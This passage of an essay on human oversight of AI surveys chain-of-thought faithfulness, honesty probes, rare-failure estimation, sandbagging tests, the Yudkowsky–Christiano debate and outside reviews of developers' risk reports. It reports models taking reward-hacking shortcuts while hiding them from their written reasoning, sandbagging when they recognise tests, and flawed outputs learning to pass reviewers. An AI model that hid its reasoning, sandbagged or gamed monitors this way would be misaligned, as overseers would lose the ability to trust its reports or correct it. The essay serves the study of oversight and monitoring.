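*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) looked for a different fault, self-contradiction, in answers to ordinary questions without planted hints. Asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, models sometimes answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of such unfaithful reasoning reached 13% for one model but was only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. The same model therefore looks almost perfectly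 faithful in this test, although it looks mostly unfaithful when tested with planted hints. Checking for contradictions catches only some omissions, because a model can hide its use of a hint without contradicting itself.

Reasoning is more informative when a model can't do the task without it. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes an experiment by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind in which a model had to solve a hard problem in one science while making its reasoning look as if it were about another. Neither of the two Gemini models tested could evade a monitoring model without help. This suggests that the flood system would probably have to write down a long calculation about the river, but might not have to write down a simple motive, such as wanting to please the council.

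That matters most when there is little other evidence of misbehavior. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. A monitor checking for dishonest code can examine the code as well as the reasoning, but a dishonest forecast may read exactly like an honest one.

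### A penalty applied by accident

Training can make this evidence worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to earn the reward without doing the task, such as writing a program that detects the tests and prints the expected answers.

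Open discussion of shortcuts in the model's reasoning, measured by how often related words appeared, fell by 61%. But according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start and 126 at the end, the number it left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. An overseer who only counted suspicious words would have thought that shortcuts had become less than half as common.

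This was a small run that didn't contribute to any product. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. Google gave the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Other developers have made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward during training. The same error affected two other Claude models and went unnoticed for a long time.

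Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not be enough either. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes small experiments in which researchers penalised only the final answer. When they penalised a model for mentioning in its answer that it had cheated, the admission disappeared from the reasoning as well.

*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* calls the earlier evidence on such damage inconsistent, because training sometimes makes reasoning less informative and sometimes doesn't. The damage is probably greatest when cheating still raises the model's reward but admitting it lowers that reward, as in Google's run. If training removed the benefit of cheating, there would be less cheating to hide.

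Reasoning can also become unreadable even when no penalty is applied to it. A reader's comment on *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* quotes a model that had begun to drop common words: "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely? Many details. Hard." People can still follow this, but the commenter saw it as a possible step towards writing that only the model can decode. The commenter suggested having another model paraphrase each sentence as it appears.

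Deliberate concealment seemed a more distant risk in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little ability to shape their reasoning on request. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better at it than other models. Nobody knew this at the model's release because the test for that ability didn't exist yet.

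A chain of thought therefore tends to be readable but only partly checkable. If the flood system writes that its forecast depends on rising rainfall, an engineer can change the rainfall figures and see whether the forecast changes. But this kind of experiment can't show that the system wrote down everything that influenced the forecast.

### Looking for honesty in the activations

Since a model's words may mislead, researchers also look for signs of honesty in its activations, usually with a *probe*. To build one, they give the model statements they know to be true or false, record its activations for each, and fit a simple rule that separates the two groups. They then apply the rule to new statements.

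*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) tested whether probes could recover correct answers from the activations of models that researchers had trained to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The probes often could, even while the model was giving the wrong answer. They also worked on harder problems than those the researchers had fitted them to.

But these researchers knew the right answers and had created the dishonesty themselves. A probe for the flood forecast would have to learn from statements whose truth people already know. Each of those statements is true exactly when people think it is, so the probe may have learned to detect human opinion instead of truth. This is the same problem as telling the direct translator from the human simulator. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says that there is no sure way to understand what a trained system believes.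 It isn't even certain that a network has anything as definite as a belief about whether the river will flood.

A probe gives a simple verdict, but the rule behind it is a list of numbers that doesn't explain it. People can check the probe's accuracy on questions with known answers, but can only hope that it is as accurate on other questions. Developers also can't safely reward a model for passing the probe, because training could change the activations that the probe reads and leave the dishonesty in place, much as the accidental penalty changed the model's words.

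Aaronson mentions a more basic limit on what anyone can learn from weights. Determining whether any input makes a network give a particular output is, in general, at least as hard as determining whether some of the numbers in a long list add up to 50. A developer who wants to know whether any request would make a system lie faces a harder version of that problem.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

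ELK was hard to turn into experiments on existing models, and ARC has moved to a more concrete goal, as *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) recounts. ARC now wants to estimate from a network's structure how often the network will fail. If a system causes a disaster on one request in a billion, a developer who tries a million requests has a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing wrong. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* looks for methods that don't depend on finding a request that triggers the failure.

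In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a disaster requires three independent conditions, each of which holds one time in a million. The chance of all three is one in 10¹⁸, so a developer would need about 10¹⁸ random tests to expect to see the disaster once. Someone who understood how the network combines the conditions could estimate each condition's probability from about 3 million samples and multiply the results.

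Multiplying gives a wrong estimate if the conditions are linked, as it does for tests that share a weakness. If one unusual kind of request meets all three conditions at once, the true rate is a trillion times the estimate. ARC therefore wants estimates that never assume unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. It calls these estimates *mechanistic*, though *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Alignment Research Center, June 2026) admits that the term has no clear definition.

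The post illustrates the idea by asking what share of the whole numbers up to about a billion have an even number of prime factors. Repeated factors count, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers at random and finds that 520 have an even number of prime factors. An ordinary sampler would estimate 52% for the whole range. A mechanistic estimator starts with a reason to expect 50% and assumes that the result for one number reveals nothing about the others. It treats the extra 20 as a fact about those 1,000 numbers alone, so its estimate for the whole range stays almost exactly at 50%, which is much closer to the truth.

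ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that, for networks with random weights, some mechanistic estimator always does at least as well on average as sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) supports this conjecture for a simple type of network. Its method starts from a statistical summary of all the inputs, such as their average and spread, and calculates how each layer changes that summary, without running any inputs through the network. For wide networks, this takes substantially less computing than sampling to reach the same accuracy.

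These networks are untrained, however, and any dangerous behaviour in a real system would come from training. ARC plans to watch the training, note each new piece of structure as it appears, and give it to the estimator. Developers could then train the model until its estimated rate of catastrophe was low enough. ARC wants to watch the training because most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, studying the finished network would be hopeless.

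In the post, ARC acknowledges that it does not fully understand any realistic example of using structure to improve estimates. It also says it has spent little time on the messy inputs that real users supply, or on defining the behaviour it wants mathematically.

Even if the programme succeeds, people will need a way to confirm an estimate of one in 10¹⁸. They can check the estimator against ordinary tests on failures that happen one time in 1,000, but then they have to trust it on much rarer ones. A conjecture by Christiano bears on whether they could do better. In a network with 20 yes-or-no inputs and 10 outputs, a disaster could be defined as all the outputs being negative. If the weights are random and each output is as likely to be negative as positive, this should happen on about one input in 1,024, or about 1,000 of the roughly one million possible inputs. It would be a remarkable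 coincidence for a network to have no such input unless something in its weights explained it.

Christiano's *No-Coincidence Conjecture* is that whenever a network has a property that random networks almost never have, there is an explanation that a computer can check quickly and that would distinguish the network from nearly all random ones. If the conjecture, which is still open, is true, people could check that some networks are safe even if nobody could understand the explanation, as with a machine-checked proof. Aaronson is sceptical because he thinks a network could have such a property for reasons too obscure for anyone to extract.

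### AI systems trained to study other AI systems

Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes handing the investigation itself to AI. Transluce, the research organisation behind the plan, would train an oversight model on a very large number of experiments on another model, so that people could ask questions about that model in plain language. One such question is when the model *sandbags*, or deliberately does worse than it can. The oversight model would turn this into a short program:

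1. Generate 20 tasks of some particular kind.
2. Give the model each task twice, once with the label "SAFETY EVAL" and once without.
3. Have another AI model score the skill of each answer from 0 to 10.
4. Report whether the average is more than 1.5 points higher without the label.

The oversight model has to find a kind of task for which the program reports a gap that large. If the model suggests a certain type of coding problem, and the scores average 8.0 without the label and 6.1 with it, a person can read the program, run it and see the gap. The evidence is readable and checkable, so a person can accept it without trusting the oversight model.

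If the search finds nothing, the person learns much less, because the oversight model may have missed the right kind of task. A model that recognises tests without a label might also sandbag in both conditions and show no gap. The score also depends on another AI model's judgement.

Steinhardt's working hypothesis is that a program like this can express any well-defined question about a model. He adds that the training data can never be "wrong", because each program's output is what happened when somebody ran it. That is true of the output, but the program may still measure something other than what the person asked about, just as a specification for sorting may permit an empty list. People can easily compare the sandbagging test with the question behind it, but they would find it much harder to agree on a program for another of his questions, whether a model has an objective that it wouldn't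 admit to if asked.

As of July 2026 this was a plan, with stages meant to show early whether it was working. Meanwhile, people can run simple versions of such experiments themselves. The council could give the flood system the same river data twice, saying once that a construction company had asked for the forecast and once that a farmers' union had. If the forecast chance of a flood fell from 70% to 40%, the council would have a reason to distrust the report, and it could confirm that reason without knowing anything about rivers.

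## What each case implies for human control

A mathematician with a certified proof and a town council with a clear report on a flood wall both decide whether to use what an AI system gave them. The mathematician has more control, because the proof checker's kernel rejects any proof that doesn't establish the formal statement, however capable the AI system is. The council can ask for an honest and complete assessment, but no automatic check rejects a report that is dishonest or incomplete.

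When work is certified but unreadable, people control the specification and the decision to use the result. The system decides whatever the specification leaves open, such as which districts lose power in an ice storm. When work is readable but unconfirmed, people control only the decision to use it. They can amend the report, perhaps by lowering the wall by half a metre, but they can't tell whether the change is an improvement. Much of their evidence also comes from the system, which chose what to include and may have learned from past approvals what readers like.

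### How much a reviewer removes

Suppose an AI system writes 100 reports and 10 have a serious flaw. A reviewer approves 95% of the sound reports and 60% of the flawed ones. On average, the reviewer approves 85.5 sound reports and 6 flawed ones, so about 6.6% of the approved reports are flawed. Without the review, 10% would have been flawed.

Now suppose the system learns to write flawed reports that pass as often as sound ones. The reviewer approves 95 reports, 9.5 of them flawed, so the flawed share is back to 10%. The reviewer still reads every report and rejects five, but rejecting five at random would work just as well. The approval rate has risen from 91.5% to 95%, which a manager could easily mistake for progress. Review can even do harm. If sound reports contain awkward caveats and flawed ones don't, the flawed ones might pass 99% of the time, and 10.4% of approved reports would then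 be flawed.

The manager could find this out by inserting reports with known flaws and counting how many pass. But someone has to know how to plant each flaw, so the test reveals little about kinds of flaw nobody has thought of.

Unlike a human reviewer, a sound proof checker can't be persuaded by the system to accept a program that doesn't meet its specification. If 10 of 100 programs don't meet theirs, the checker rejects all 10. The remaining errors are in the specifications. If the specifications for 3 of the other 90 programs are wrong, 3.3% of the accepted programs are flawed. Training can raise this figure too, because a system rewarded for passing may find loopholes. But once somebody notices a loophole and closes it, the checker applies the corrected specification to every later program that uses it. Nobody can correct a reviewer's blind spot this way, because it isn't written down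 and the reviewer may not know about it.

### Could a checkable output make the world safe?

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people can't make the world safe by using only those outputs of a powerful AI system that they have checked. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He makes the argument in several places, and it can be set out like this:

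1. A careful developer can't make the world safe just by building weak systems, because other developers will later be able to build dangerous ones, and one of them will.
2. Somebody therefore has to carry out a "pivotal act" that stops the others. His example is destroying all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to indicate how powerful the act would have to be.
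3. People can't work out how to do anything like this themselves, so the AI system's plan must rely on something they don't know.
4. People who lack that knowledge can't work out everything the plan would do.
5. A system that wants to deceive people can choose a plan that looks harmless.
6. So no plan is both powerful enough to make the world safe and checkable by people before they use it.

In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano accepts much of the first premise, including that an agreement not to build powerful AI would be hard to reach. But the premise would fail if governments made every developer follow the same adequate safety rules. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks something like this will probably be necessary, with shared technical standards enforced across the industry and internationally. Yudkowsky expects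 that restraint by the leading developers would only buy time unless hardware and software progress both stopped everywhere.

Christiano rejects the second premise. He thinks aligned AI systems could greatly reduce the danger without any single decisive act, by advancing safety research, demonstrating the risk convincingly and using up opportunities that a hostile system could have exploited to grow. Each contribution might then be small enough to check. Yudkowsky's evidence against this is that nobody has named a weak act that would stop the next developer. That is a reasonable objection to relying on any one weak act, but it doesn't show that the combined effect of thousands would be insufficient.

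The step from the third premise to the fourth is the weakest, because people can often check what they couldn't have found. Nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, yet volunteers confirmed Claude's proof within days. Yudkowsky writes that if humans can fully understand all the effects of an AI system's plan in some domain, the system must be much weaker than they are in that domain. That may be true of understanding, but the proof shows it isn't true of checking. However, a theorem has no physical effects, and people lack the world models needed to check most plans that do. They need to rule out a plan's disastrous effects, but they don't need to foresee every effect, as Yudkowsky's wording suggests they do.

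Yudkowsky compares such a plan to an air conditioner design shown to someone from the thirteenth century. They couldn't see from the design why the air comes out cold, because the cooling depends on laws of physics they don't know, but they could build the machine and feel the air. A trial can replace understanding when failure does little harm. Yudkowsky would answer that a sufficiently dangerous system allows no second try, because a failure kills everyone. Christiano agrees that people have to get the first critical try right, but he expects them to learn a great deal from experiments before it.

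To support the fifth premise, Yudkowsky points out that nobody could guarantee the plans of an equally intelligent person who was trying to fool them. Christiano calls the claim that people couldn't verify such plans "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. He says he mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them. His appeal to experience is weaker than it sounds, since most researchers aren't trying to deceive the people who check their work.

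Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason not to ask a powerful system for one grand plan and carry it out after reading it. It doesn't show that checkable outputs would achieve little when combined. The difficulty with Christiano's alternative is that it relies on AI to advance safety research, much of which people can't easily confirm.

### Using AI only for checkable work

A cautious organisation could use AI only where people can check the result. This would allow most formal mathematics, programs with good specifications, and searches for things that are easy to confirm once found, such as bugs.

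It would also allow some official decisions. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extends proof-carrying code to an AI system's answers. An authority publishes its rules in a form that a computer can check, and the AI system returns each answer with a proof that it follows from those rules and the signed documents supplied. Independent programs check the proof. Before acting, the user records a cryptographic commitment in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. The commitment covers the question, the rules, the answer, the proof, the checker's version and the time. The user reveals the proof only in an audit, and the commitment prevents anyone from substituting a better justification after something goes wrong.

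Avni and colleagues use a tax calculation as one of their working examples. Suppose the tax is 20% of income above £10,000, and the documents show an income of £35,000. The system can prove that the tax is £5,000. If the taxpayer hid another £15,000, the proof is still valid, but the tax should have been £8,000. Their method doesn't cover whether the documents are authentic or the rules are correct, and it doesn't cover ordinary prose.

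Work that can be checked can still be harmful. A program that breaks into a bank's computers is easy to check, because it either gets in or doesn't. A certificate also covers only the output. An agent that delivers a valid proof may have misused its internet connection while looking for it. An organisation would still need to restrict what people ask for and what the system can access.

Under this policy the organisation would have to do without strategies, forecasts and most advice from AI. The flood council could have an AI system check the soil measurements, but an engineer would have to write the recommendation. If the AI system forecasts floods better than the engineer, more of the town's houses will flood because of the policy. The council may have no way to tell whether this is happening, because it can't confirm the AI system's forecast.

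Competition adds to the pressure to go beyond checkable work, because a consultancy that sells only checkable work will lose clients to one that also sells strategies. Yudkowsky calls the general problem the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff, and notes that building something as safe as a sponge doesn't stop another company from building something dangerous. Christiano adds that companies can probably make valuable products without solving the alignment problem, so the market won't force them to solve it.

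An organisation can also abandon the policy without noticing. Its staff might start to count a program as checked once it passes a few tests, or a strategy once a second AI system approves it. The policy makes most sense as a default for consequential work where a certificate is practical to obtain. As a rule for all uses of AI, it would probably need outside enforcement to last.

### Safety research and risk reports

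AI safety research includes both kinds of work. If an AI system finds a request that makes another model lie, anyone with access to that model can try the request. If it concludes that a new training method produces honest models, people may follow the whole argument and still not know whether to believe it. Christiano expects AI systems to propose ideas, recognise problems with them and suggest changes well before they can double the pace of AI research. Of these three contributions, recognising problems is the easiest to check. A developer could therefore use AI freely to look for flaws in safety arguments, but be much slower to accept safety arguments that AI writes.

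AI developers also publish readable reports on the risks from their own models, but outsiders can confirm very little of what these reports conclude. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. One is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behavior.

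The model can influence some of this evidence. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR (2026) made a similar point in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how well the alignment tests would detect a problem if the model knew it was being tested. The August report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. A favourable review is weak evidence, because a misaligned model would also have a reason to give one.

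Outside reviewers can help. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. So they accepted the conclusion but not all of the case for it, and their main reason will get weaker as models become more capable.

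Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An ordinary reader could have understood every sentence of the public report and still come away with too favourable a view of the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing.

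Outsiders can settle only some questions about a developer's safety argument. In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anyone with the survey responses could confirm that mistake. METR also criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, which are matters of judgement. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

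### Evidence that other people can examine

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in September 2026 that it is too early to talk mainly about "verifying" developers' safety claims, because most are too vague to verify or disprove. Developers report results on alignment tests, for example, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra wants developers and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that investigators weren't lying, but they could form their own views on the difficult scientific questions.

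Publication would let rival developers copy safety methods that work and scientists who don't profit from faster progress help set the standards. It would also let people judge whether investigators were thorough or lenient, which they can't do if only the verdict is published.

Six weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how hard this is. METR had extensive access and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had particular reason to want to see it. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.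 In METR's earlier pilot study of four companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies redacted nothing that mattered to the conclusions, apart from items the report noted.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate just below 2, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added that a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate but did not tell readers how close that estimate was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe,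 but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends a different arrangement. The company says that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it gives a team from METR access like an employee's and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. The reason for secrecy is serious, because details that speed up other developers could increase the risk. The access lets a few independent experts check much more than they could from outside. But everyone else has to take more on trust, because they can't repeat METR's assessment without the evidence that Anthropic redacted. With the Riemann proof, anyone with a powerful enough computer can run a kernel on it again.

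### Rules for accepting outputs

An organisation could decide in advance what it will require before it acts on an AI system's output. The right requirement depends on what people need to do with the output and what happens if it is wrong:

| Situation | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A specification covers everything that matters | A certificate | Using a certified theorem in another proof |
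| No good specification exists, and somebody must answer for the choice | An explanation that others can test | Choosing between two designs for a school |
| A specification covers the worst dangers, but people must handle what it leaves out | A certificate and an explanation | Installing a program that runs a power grid |
| Nobody can confirm the output, but people can undo its effects in time | A limit on use that they can reverse | Trying out a new bus timetable |
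| Nobody can confirm the output or undo its effects | Evidence that doesn't come from the system, or a decision not to proceed | Publishing a model's weights, which nobody can recall |

Requiring explanations can weaken human oversight. Lumbroso cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether or not it was right. In a 2025 study, Kim and colleagues found the same tendency with language models, but people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency.

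Lumbroso therefore proposes that every consequential choice come with a "falsifier", a condition under which the system would have recommended something else. His format for recording a choice also lists the options, the recommendation, the reasons and the level of confidence. A second reader uses the record to predict what the system will do if some circumstance changes, and then somebody tests the prediction. The flood report might include the condition that the wall would be unnecessary if the dam upstream could hold 20% more water. The council can then change that figure and run the system again. If the system still recommends the wall, the stated reason was wrong. If the recommendation changes, the council knows that the explanation matches the system's behaviour in that respect, but it still doesn't know whether the flood forecast is right.

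Recorded reasons also let reviewers audit individual decisions. Lumbroso describes a study of criminal sentencing in Virginia, where judges used their discretion differently along racial lines for defendants with identical risk scores. The judges didn't have to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, so the pattern emerged only when researchers analysed many cases together.

Restricting an AI system to reversible decisions with small losses can protect people even after review stops working. Suppose a system writes 100 bus timetables, 10 of them flawed, and each flawed one costs the town at most £2,000 before staff notice and bring back the old one. With the reviewer from the earlier example, 6 flawed timetables get through, costing up to £12,000. If flawed timetables come to pass review as often as sound ones, an average of 9.5 get through, at an average cost of up to £19,000,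 and the town can afford either amount.

This works only if somebody notices the harm and can restore the old arrangement without the AI system's cooperation. If every new timetable were slightly worse than it could have been, people might not notice. Anthropic's risk report makes separate claims about this kind of danger, which it calls "diffuse sandbagging", and about threats that nobody could reverse. An arrangement can also stop being reversible. If the town dismisses everyone who knows how to write a timetable, it can go back to the old timetable but can't adapt it when a bridge closes.

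The flood wall is harder, because the town can't easily undo the building work or a flood. Refusing to act on the report doesn't avoid the risk, since the river may flood anyway. The council could make part of the decision reversible by putting up removable barriers for two winters, or by building foundations strong enough to carry a higher wall later. For the parts it can't reverse, it needs evidence from outside the AI system, such as an engineer's own survey of the ground. It can still give the engineer the report as a list of things to investigate.
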